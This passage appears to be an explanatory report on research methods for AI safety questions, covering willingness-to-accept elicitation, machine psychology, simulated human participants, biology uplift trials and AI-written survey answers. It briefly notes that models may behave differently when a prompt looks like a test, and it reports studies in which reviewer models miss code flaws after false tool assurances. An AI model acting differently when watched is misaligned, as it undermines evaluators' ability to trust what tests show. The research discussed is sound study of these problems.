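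Researchers can also reverse the procedure to measure how much payment people require to accept a risk. A participant could state the smallest payment for which they would let an AI agent do a task that might lose them $20 of their bonus. The computer then draws an offer. If the offer is at least as large as the stated amount, the participant receives the offer and the agent does the task.

For probabilities, researchers use scoring rules. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who reports a probability *r* pays a penalty of (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and *r*² if it doesn't. If they really believe the probability is *q*, they expect a penalty of

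*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when *r* equals *q*, so a forecaster who wants the smallest expected penalty should be honest. But the rule works badly for rare events because it barely penalizes rounding a small probability down to zero. Someone who believes a risk is 1 in 1,000 but reports zero raises their expected penalty by only 0.001², or one in a million. Even if the full penalty were $1,000, the false report would cost them a tenth of a cent on average.

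### Why catastrophes are different

The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure requires researchers to carry out the deal a participant accepts. They can let a participant risk $20, but they can't ethically expose someone to a real chance of dying in a disaster, especially one that would also kill other people. Scoring rules reward forecasters only after the outcome is known, so someone who correctly predicts human extinction will never collect the reward. Rewards for forecasts about 2100 would also come too late to motivate most people alive today.

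In its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. Researchers can check those predictions within months. The participants who best predicted others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of every extinction risk.

This doesn't show that the lower estimates were right. People often assume that others think as they do, so those with unusual views will tend to predict the group badly even if their views are correct. The participants most worried about AI did overestimate how worried the others were. Paying people to predict each other could also encourage them to copy the majority.

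The institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well for 2024 and 2030 also forecast well for 2050. That would be better evidence about the forecasters, but skill at predicting ordinary events may not carry over to an event that has never happened. Few people changed their minds after discussion in the tournament. Experts ended with a median estimate of a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, compared with 1% for the skilled forecasters.

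### Can an average justify imposing a risk?

Even if researchers overcame these problems and found that the average person would accept a certain risk from AI, some people would still refuse it, and the study might not identify them. In Bracic and colleagues' experiment, every visit involved AI, so even patients who did not want AI had to choose a visit that used it.

In the assistant example, if people can also choose neither, and that option has a score of −1.0, the formula predicts that 54% will choose neither, 27% B and 20% A. B would still beat A by 57% to 43% among those who choose an assistant, but most people would want neither. Lundgren and Tallberg partly avoided this problem by also asking people to rate each proposal, and even the less popular kinds scored above the midpoint on average.

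Economists sometimes use the Kaldor–Hicks criterion to defend a policy, arguing that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. For example, a town of 100 people might consider using an AI system to dispatch ambulances. Ninety residents would each pay $10 to have it, and ten would each need $50 to accept the risk of errors. The gains of $900 exceed the losses of $500, so the average resident gains $4. But unless the ten receive their $50, the policy makes them worse off for the benefit of the others. If one of them would refuse any sum, no payment can make the policy acceptable to everyone.

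The best argument against requiring unanimous consent is that nobody could live under such a rule. Drivers impose risks on pedestrians who never agreed to them. A single objector could also block an ambulance system that would save many lives, and the people who died waiting for an ambulance wouldn't have consented to that either. Refusing a technology also exposes people to risks, so the wishes of those who refuse can't automatically decide the matter.

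An average is a more reasonable guide when the risk is small and reversible, when the people who bear it also benefit, and when those who object can opt out or receive compensation. A clinic can meet most of these conditions by offering a human doctor to patients who want one. Willingness to pay is a less fair guide when incomes differ widely. If two people dislike errors equally but a dollar matters four times as much to the poorer one, that person will pay only a quarter as much to avoid them. An average in dollars therefore gives more weight to the richer person's safety.

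A risk of human extinction meets almost none of these conditions. Nobody can opt out, and nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. If a majority accepted such a risk in return for faster progress, they would also be accepting it for the minority, and for children and future generations, who cannot take part in a survey of adults.

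## Can the same methods be used on AI models, and can models replace human participants?

Surveys and choice experiments with human participants are slow and expensive, but researchers can put the same questions to a language model in minutes. Some do this to learn about the model itself, for instance whether its advice is biased. Others use the model as a substitute for human participants in order to learn about people.

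A model can make better decisions than most people and, for that reason, be a poor substitute for them in a study. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine receiving $1,000, then choosing between a further $500 for certain and an even chance of a further $1,000 or nothing. Most took the $500. When people instead imagined receiving $2,000, then choosing between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing, most gambled. In both problems, the choice is between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. A model that made the same choice both times might be a better financial adviser than most people, but it would not reproduce the way they switched.

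### Studying a model through its behaviour

In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) proposed treating language models as participants in psychology experiments. They prefer to observe a model's behaviour rather than ask it about itself, because its answers to personality questionnaires change with the instructions it receives. Outsiders can also study the behaviour of commercial models whose inner workings are secret.

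Jackson, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *AI Behavioral Science*, add methods from economics, such as inferring a goal from choices. Suppose a model picks $5 for itself and $5 for a partner over $8 for itself and nothing for the partner. It also picks $8 for itself and nothing for the partner over $2 for itself and $8 for the partner. If *w* is the weight on the partner's dollars relative to its own, the choices imply

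5 + 5*w* > 8 and 8 > 2 + 8*w*

so *w* lies between 0.6 and 0.75. The model acts as if a partner's dollar were worth 60 to 75 cents of its own. Researchers can use this to predict its choices in other games and check the predictions. But the weight only summarises behaviour, and it may change if the prompt gives the model a different role.

### An anchoring test, step by step

In the classic test of anchoring, people saw a random number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members are African countries. Those who had seen 65 gave higher estimates than those who had seen 10. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) turned this test into a prompt for models. The prompt begins "The roulette wheel landed on 10", then asks whether the percentage is larger or smaller than 10 and for a best guess. A second version replaces 10 with 65.

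Models usually generate answers partly at random, so one answer to each version tells us little. Suppose we send each version 100 times, in a new conversation each time, and the average guesses are 34 after the low number and 45 after the high one. Then

anchoring index = (45 − 34) / (65 − 10) = 0.2

An index of 0 means that the number had no effect, and 1 means that the guesses moved as far as the number did.

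A hundred answers from one model to the same question show how that model responds to that question, and they can't be treated like answers from a hundred people. Another question might give a different result, so researchers need many questions as well as many samples. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) gave seven models 30 workplace scenarios, five for each of six biases, and collected ten answers to each version of a scenario. The five scenarios for anchoring, one of the biases, count as five observations, however many answers the models give.

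Anchoring was the only bias that went in the same direction as in humans. Four of the others leaned the opposite way in all seven models, although only the reversal for framing was statistically reliable. Letting models reason for longer did not reliably reduce bias, but the experiment didn't test very long reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only 620 tokens (words or parts of words) and GPT-5.1 only 118, even when they were allowed 8,192. Telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios. That is promising, but if the instruction had no effect, all five would still move in the same direction by chance about one time in 16.

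### When is a "bias" really a bias?

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found that anchoring in one of OpenAI's open models depended on the subject of the question. The typical anchoring index was 0 for general knowledge and between 0.90 and 1.01 for invented quantities, compared with about 0.49 in people. When a quantity is invented, the number in the prompt is the only information available, so using it may be sensible. A model's confidence may matter more than its knowledge. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models can resist anchors when they are confident but wrong, and follow them when they are right but unsure.

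Another problem is that training data include descriptions of famous experiments and their results. Bose repeated Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people compare the lengths of lines after several actors have given the same wrong answer. People go along with the actors about a third of the time. The OpenAI model never went along with the group when the prompt described an ordinary group task, but it did so 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. In some replies it gave the correct length and then followed the group anyway. With unfamiliar symbols instead of lines, the 83% rate fell to 39%. A researcher who mentioned Asch in the prompt could therefore report a strong bias that would not appear in ordinary use.

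A model's familiarity with a test can also hide a weakness. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the classic errors found in earlier studies, but warns that this does not necessarily mean they reason better. To reduce the effect of familiarity, Hagendorff and colleagues recommend keeping a test's structure while changing its wording, characters and order. Valencia-Clavijo left the United Nations question out of the overall results for the same reason.

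Small changes in wording can alter models' answers too. In *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), more detailed prompts increased models' resistance to one bias by up to 14.9% and reduced their resistance to another by up to 8.8%. Jackson and colleagues therefore want researchers to test many paraphrases and report how much the results vary. They also recommend recording the exact model and date, because a company can change a model without telling anyone. Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test.

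### Models that accept a tool's assurances

Some of these tendencies matter because models now do checking that people used to do. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested models that look for security flaws in computer code with help from an analysis program. The models examined pairs of functions, one flawed and one repaired. Sometimes the researchers replaced the program's true notes with false claims that a missing safety check was present or that an existing one was missing.

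False assurances reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models often looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. In a replication with seven new models, false assurances again had more influence than false alarms.

This resembles automation bias in people, and differences in effort may help explain it. A reader can refute a false alarm by finding one line of code, but to refute a false assurance they have to search the whole function and find nothing. Liu and Gao tested only models, so we can't tell whether people would have done better on the same code.

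Prompts that told models to be more careful did not reliably help. Checking each note in a separate request before the main review recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model, but the gain for a second model was smaller and not statistically significant. An employer who uses one AI system to check another's work should therefore test the checking system with false assurances as well as false alarms.

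### How a model stands in for people

A simulated participant is a language model prompted to respond to a study as a person would. The simplest method is to describe someone in the prompt, such as a 45-year-old nurse who rarely uses computers, and ask the survey questions. Each interview costs pennies. The ability of language models to answer as people do also lets bots answer online surveys meant for people.

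Researchers can also train a model on human choices. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) turned 160 psychology experiments into text, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. They trained an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the person had seen and done so far. They kept the model's original parameters fixed and trained only a set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

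The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to the choice a person actually made, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and specialised psychological models 0.56. We can turn these scores back into typical probabilities:

exp(−0.44) ≈ 64%, exp(−0.58) ≈ 56%, exp(−0.56) ≈ 57%

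Centaur was clearly better, but much of what people chose remained unpredictable.

Predicting new people in a familiar experiment is easier than predicting a new experiment. Centaur kept its advantage when a game about spaceships became one about magic carpets, and when a task had three options instead of two. On logic questions, a subject absent from Centaur's training, the typical probability given to people's actual answers rose from about 15% with Llama to 19% with Centaur. The questions came from a study that adapted a law school admission test, which normally offers five options. If the adapted questions also had five, random guessing would have given each answer a 20% probability, about the same as Centaur's result.

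Models can also predict the overall result of an experiment. Jackson and colleagues describe a 2026 study in *Nature* by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and others, in which the effects that models predicted correlated strongly with the real ones. But the models overestimated the size of the effects, and the correlations were weaker for mega-studies, which test many treatments at once.

A model's predictions can correlate strongly with human results and still be wrong about the size of the effects. Suppose three messages actually change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9. The correlation is perfect, so the model would correctly identify the best message. But a researcher who used its predictions to plan a study would recruit far too few people, because detecting an effect a third as large takes about nine times as many participants.

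### Too little variety, too much rationality

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models with real data from economic games, personality surveys and other tasks. It ranked the models on predicting individual people and, separately, on reproducing the whole range of human answers.

| Model in Huang and colleagues' benchmark | Rank for individuals | Rank for the range of answers | Spread of answers, as a share of people's |
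|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 3 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 1 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 9 | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 11 | 63% |
| Centaur | 18 | 2 | 93% |

Even the best models often predicted individuals' survey answers incorrectly. Given someone's demographic details, the top model got 32% of their answers right, compared with 24% for the weakest. When models were given all of the person's other answers, the best accuracy was 49%.

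The narrow spread is a serious problem for research on harm, because harm often falls on people with unusual reactions. Suppose scores for dependence on a chatbot follow a normal curve, and people need help if they score at least two standard deviations above the average, as about 23 in 1,000 would. In a simulation with the right average but only 60% of the spread, the same threshold would be 3.3 of the simulation's standard deviations above the average. Only about 0.4 in 1,000 simulated people would reach it, so the simulation would miss more than 98% of the cases.

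Adding simulated participants doesn't solve this if they all come from the same model. Bose tried to reproduce the false consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their opinions. Copies of the model agreed with each other far more than people do, but their estimates of agreement stayed moderate, so they appeared to underestimate it, the reverse of the human bias.

Simulated people can also be too rational. The Behavioural Insights Team reports that language models predict more rational behaviour than people actually show, for instance in choices between gambles. Training on human choices, as with Centaur, is one remedy. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that larger or more advanced models gave more rational answers to questions about probabilities but more human-like answers to questions about preferences, such as Kahneman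 and Tversky's gambles. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions about beliefs rationally, so as a simulated participant it would have made none of the errors people usually make on them. The models in that study are now old, but the difference between beliefs and preferences suggests that no single correction can make a model behave like a person.

Simulations of minority groups are harder to check because little data about these groups exists, which is also part of why researchers want to simulate them. Jackson and colleagues also cite evidence that AI-generated answers can over-represent young people with high incomes. Describing a person's background in the prompt sometimes reduces this bias.

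A simulated experiment can change something the researcher meant to hold constant. Jackson and colleagues cite Gui and Toubia's finding that a model told that a product has a high price also infers that competing products are expensive. In a simulated choice experiment on safer AI assistants, this could make people seem less sensitive to price than they are.

### When is simulation defensible?

Simulation is easiest to defend when real people will soon test the result, because a mistake by the model then wastes only a little time and money. A researcher planning a study of manipulative chatbots could use simulated participants to find confusing questions or mistakes in the script. They could also have a model rank 50 possible warnings, then test the top five on people, along with five chosen at random to see whether the ranking helped.

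Using simulated participants to estimate over-reliance is riskier, but researchers could check the method by testing whether simulated participants accept wrong answers about as often as Shaw and Nave's real participants did. Unpublished results would make a better test, because the published ones may be in the model's training data. A match would support using the method for similar questions and groups, but would be weaker evidence that it works for a month of use or a very different product.

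Researchers can't justify using simulation alone to estimate a harm that nobody has measured in people, such as how many teenagers would become dependent on a new companion app. Simulating a million teenagers would give a very narrow confidence interval, but the interval would describe the model's answers rather than real teenagers. Jackson and colleagues recommend treating such results as hypotheses and testing them on whatever human sample is available. A trial with 200 teenagers might find only a few cases, but researchers could calculate how far off the estimate might be by chance, whereas they can't calculate how far a model differs from the people it imitates.

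## How should these studies be designed, and when can their results be trusted?

Studies of real people can mislead too, for reasons that depend on the method. The table lists the method best suited to each of six safety questions.

| Safety question | Method | Outcome measured | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people accept wrong AI answers? | Experiment that randomises whether the AI is right | Share of right and wrong answers accepted | Errors are usually far more common than in real use |
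| Do people cheat through AI? | Game with money at stake | Gap between reported and true results | Small sums and no punishment |
| Can AI manipulate people? | Persuasion trial | Change in beliefs or actions, compared with a control group | A paid audience that hears one side |
| Do products steer their users? | Audit study | How often real products use a tactic | No measure of the effect on users |
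| Which risks will people accept? | Discrete choice experiment | Weight of each feature in people's choices | Hypothetical choices |
| Does AI change people over time? | Longitudinal trial | Skills or well-being after weeks or months | Participants drop out and models change |

### Human uplift trials

Governments and AI companies also want to know whether AI helps people do something dangerous, such as make a weapon. In a human uplift trial, researchers randomly give some participants access to an AI and compare their performance with the rest. Having participants do the real task would be unethical, so they do safer work that needs similar skills, or write plans for experts to grade.

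In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves a series of biology tasks. All of them had the internet, and half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, though people with AI tended to get further through the individual steps.

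AI helped novices much more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy on biology questions from about 5% to over 17%. The paper reports this as "4.16×" more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4. The two results are compatible, because someone can get the right answer from a chatbot and still fail at the lab work. A test of knowledge is therefore a poor substitute for a test of practical skill. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a study measures what we care about.

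A trial can also cover only a few of the routes to a goal. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials. One warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, set the threshold for a worrying result in advance, so that nobody could move it after seeing the data. They used three groups: one planned without AI, one planned with it, and one planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with AI on the second. They confirmed uplift in only one of the four weapon categories they tested.

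The design separates help with starting a plan from help with improving one. But nobody revised a plan without AI, so any improvement on the second day could come partly from having more time. A fourth group that revised its plans using only the internet would control for this.

### How many participants are enough?

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose reviewers catch 20% of an AI's errors, and we want to know whether training raises this to 25%. Each person reviews one output with an error in it. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

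*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle bracket measures how much results vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the effect. Because of that square, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people.

With 100 people per group, the study would have only about a 13% chance of detecting the improvement from training. It would have 80% power only if training raised the share to about 38%. A significant result from a study this small would also exaggerate the effect, because the observed gap would have to be at least about 12 points, more than double the true one.

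Researchers can recruit fewer people by having each person review several outputs, but the savings are limited because careful people tend to be careful every time. If each person reviews 20 outputs and the results for one person have a correlation of 0.2, those 20 reviews are worth about four independent ones, and the study needs about 260 people per group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which requires more people. At that level, a study in which each person reviews one output would need about 1,850 people per group.

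Most uplift trials are far smaller, with a median of 110 participants in total in Paskov and colleagues' sample. By the formula above, Hong and colleagues' trial could reliably detect an effect only if AI raised completion from about 7% to about 22% or more. Their 95% interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold effect, but its interval also included no effect. "No significant difference" therefore doesn't mean that AI was no help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, recommends that researchers say plainly what a small uplift trial lacks the power to show.

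Small studies are useful for finding faults in a design before anyone pays for a large study. The UK AI Security Institute has called for such studies in research on human oversight.

### Compared with what?

An uplift figure means little without a description of the control group. Suppose people complete 30% of a task with no help, 50% with a search engine, 60% with an AI and 65% with a human expert. The AI's uplift is then 30, 10 or minus 5 percentage points, depending on the control group. Paskov and colleagues found that control groups range from basic internet search to help from human experts. For most safety decisions, the best comparison is with whatever people would otherwise use.

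Comparing people who use AI with people who use only the internet is getting harder because search engines now include AI answers. Control participants can also use a chatbot at home, whereas those in a drug trial usually can't get the drug. Hong and colleagues lent participants laptops and blocked AI on both the laptops and the network. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group said they had occasionally used AI. Excluding them did not change the conclusions.

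### Expectations and small stakes

In a drug trial, a dummy pill stops patients from knowing which treatment they have. People who chat with an AI usually know they are doing so, and those who expect it to help may work harder or check less. Some also guess what the researchers hope to find and act in ways that support it.

Some study designs partly address these problems. Hong and colleagues had assessors judge the results without knowing who had used AI. Glickman and Sharot swapped the labels on human and AI advice to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of people's expectations of AI. Researchers can also observe what people do in a setting that seems unconnected to the study, such as a separate petition website.

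Low stakes are harder to fix. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't justify causing real harm in an experiment, so they used small losses as a sign of what larger ones might look like. But small stakes can distort results in either direction. Someone who lets a chatbot invest a one-dollar bonus may be much more careful with a pension, so the experiment may overstate the danger. An uplift trial may understate the danger, because a determined attacker would persist for longer than a paid volunteer. Researchers can check for these distortions by varying the stakes within the experiment. If people behave the same way for 10 cents and for $10, researchers have somewhat more reason to expect the same at $1,000.

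### Who takes part, and where?

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, settings, tasks and AI systems. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) describes two studies of AI tutors by one researcher. In one, a little maths practice with AI seemed to help struggling middle-school pupils. In the other, an AI assistant made college students less engaged and lowered their grades. The students and the tools both differed, so we can't generalise from either result to AI tutoring as a whole.

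Many experiments recruit through online panels in the United States or the UK, and their results may not apply elsewhere. Akbulut and colleagues got different results in India on most of their measures. Recruiting other groups can be expensive or, in the case of a representative sample of terrorists, impossible. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had used law students because practising lawyers cost too much.

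*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to state which people, tasks and systems their findings should apply to, and to treat a single study as evidence about one combination of these. Repeating a study in a few very different places is usually more informative than adding participants from the same panel, because a larger sample narrows the confidence interval only for the kind of people who join that panel.

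### AI-written answers in online surveys

Some participants in online studies now get a chatbot to answer for them. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on two recruitment platforms in the summer of 2025. They flagged anyone who admitted to using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it, which was 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, so the true rate for Prolific could be from about 2% to 19%.

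A study funded by Prolific produced much lower figures, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Part of the gap arises because Xu and Malkin included people who used AI for a single written answer, while Prolific's researchers were mainly looking for bots that fill in the whole survey.

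Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a fully automated program that answered surveys plausibly and evaded the usual quality checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood had overstated the threat and confused separate risks. One of these critics works for Prolific and led the Prolific study, so the reply and that study are not independent sources of reassurance.

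Prolific's detector made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. But the test used only five AI tools, and a program built to avoid detection might evade it. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check the detector because Prolific has not released it. For now, the evidence suggests that bots are rare on the better panels, that people pasting in AI text are more common, and that Mechanical Turk is unsafe for this kind of research.

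Suppose AI-generated answers are equally common in both groups of an experiment and are unaffected by the treatment. If 8% of participants paste them in, a true effect of 5 points shrinks to 4.6, and the study needs about 18% more people to detect it as reliably. At 83.7%, the effect shrinks to 0.8 points, and the study needs nearly 40 times as many people. Research on over-reliance also has a problem if people in the group without AI secretly consult a chatbot, because the experiment is then comparing two groups that both use AI.

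Xu and Malkin tested ways to stop participants from using AI. When they asked Prolific participants not to use it, the number flagged fell from four in 50 to none, but that difference could easily be chance. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of the responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

Detecting AI use worked better than preventing it. Besides recording keystrokes and pasted text, researchers can ask questions that people and chatbots tend to answer differently. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of suspected AI users wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while most other people wrote "round" or "circle". Newer models' answers may not differ from people's in this way, so researchers will have to keep changing the questions.

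Many researchers who collect written answers online do not check whether AI generated them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 such researchers, and 44 had noticed AI-generated answers. Only five of the 44 had used automated detection tools, and about one in seven had kept the suspect answers and treated them like the rest.

### When the model is already out of date

Hong and colleagues collected their trial data in the summer of 2025 and published in February 2026. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, notes that companies launched four new leading models during the eight weeks of the trial. In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reported that current models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that had misled the participants. The trial remains good evidence about mid-2025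 models, but it does not justify reassurance about today's models.

Models can also change during a study. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, and the interviewee could not get the earlier version back. If some participants use a model before an update and others use it afterwards, the results combine the effects of two different versions.

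When evidence is slow to arrive, policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

Some results last longer than others. Consider the number of wrong answers that people accept:

wrong answers accepted = wrong answers given × share of wrong answers that people accept

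If a model gives 20 wrong answers in 100 and people accept 80% of them, they accept 16. The error rate depends on the model and may be out of date within months, but researchers can measure it again in days without recruiting anyone. The acceptance rate depends mostly on people, so if next year's model gives only 5 wrong answers in 100, the old rate of 80% suggests that people will accept about 4.

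Xu and Malkin make a similar argument, that findings about how people use models outlast findings about the models. But human behaviour changes too. People might check a better model's answers less often, and if they accepted 90% of its wrong answers, the 4 would become 4.5. People also gain experience, and one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected that a complete novice would get little help from AI at first but might succeed after six months of practice. Findings about how people respond to confident wrong answers should stay accurate longer than findings about how often models give them, but researchers still need to repeat the measurements from time to time.

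An experiment goes out of date more slowly if the researchers script the AI's answers, as Shaw and Nave did. It also helps to publish the test materials, as Akbulut and colleagues did, so that another team could run the same study on a new model. AI companies could also guarantee researchers access to a fixed version of a model until a study ends.

METR proposes running large uplift trials about twice a year, or continuously if necessary, with quicker automated tests in between. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that went on fixed costs, so testing an extra model would add little to the total. Each round of trials should include the previous round's model as well as the new one, so that researchers can tell changes in the people from changes in the model. If people do better with the old model than they did in the previous round, the improvement comes from the people.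 METR concedes that waiting for the next round makes sense only if a company can tighten its safeguards afterwards, which it can't do once it has released a model for anyone to download.

Evidence reviews also need regular updates. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) grew from 20 papers in March to 52 in November, and it still warns against generalising its findings across American schools.

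### What experiments leave out

Some critics think better experiments would still miss the main problem. In a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Mona Sloane and Emanuel Moss argued that AI developers should use all of the social sciences, including qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. According to Experientia's *AI's social sciences deficit*, they wrote that "AI does not fail people in a lab", but in real life.

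An experiment could test whether Sarah, the hiring manager, catches more biased scores when she has more time. It would not reveal why her employer gives her so little time, who profits from the tool, or what happens to staff who complain about it. A researcher who spent a month in the office might learn that all the staff distrust the scores but are afraid to overrule them. In that case, a clearer screen or better training would help very little.

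*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should not aim for statistical power. After trying its protocol on volunteers, the team concluded that a detailed description of how AI changes people's behaviour is more useful than a yes-or-no test.

Experimenters can reply that description alone doesn't establish causes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that if an organisation's performance improves after it adopts AI, the cause could be another change or the adopters' enthusiasm. Interviews can also miss influences that people underestimate. Glickman and Sharot's participants, for example, underestimated how much the biased algorithm influenced them.

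Experiments can also address some questions about institutions. An employer could randomly choose which teams may overrule an AI tool without a manager's approval, and companies that release a product in stages could let researchers compare early and late users. But nobody can randomly assign a country's labour laws or a company's dominance of a market, so questions about power on that scale need other methods.

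The dispute is sharpest over what to do first with a limited budget. If a decision depends on a number, such as whether uplift exceeds a threshold, description can't replace an adequately powered trial. If nobody yet knows how a harm arises, a large trial may precisely measure the wrong thing. The two approaches can also gain from each other. Rodriguez and colleagues read the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from Hong and colleagues' trial and found that bad advice from the models probably caused some of the failures that had looked like a lack of hands-on skill.
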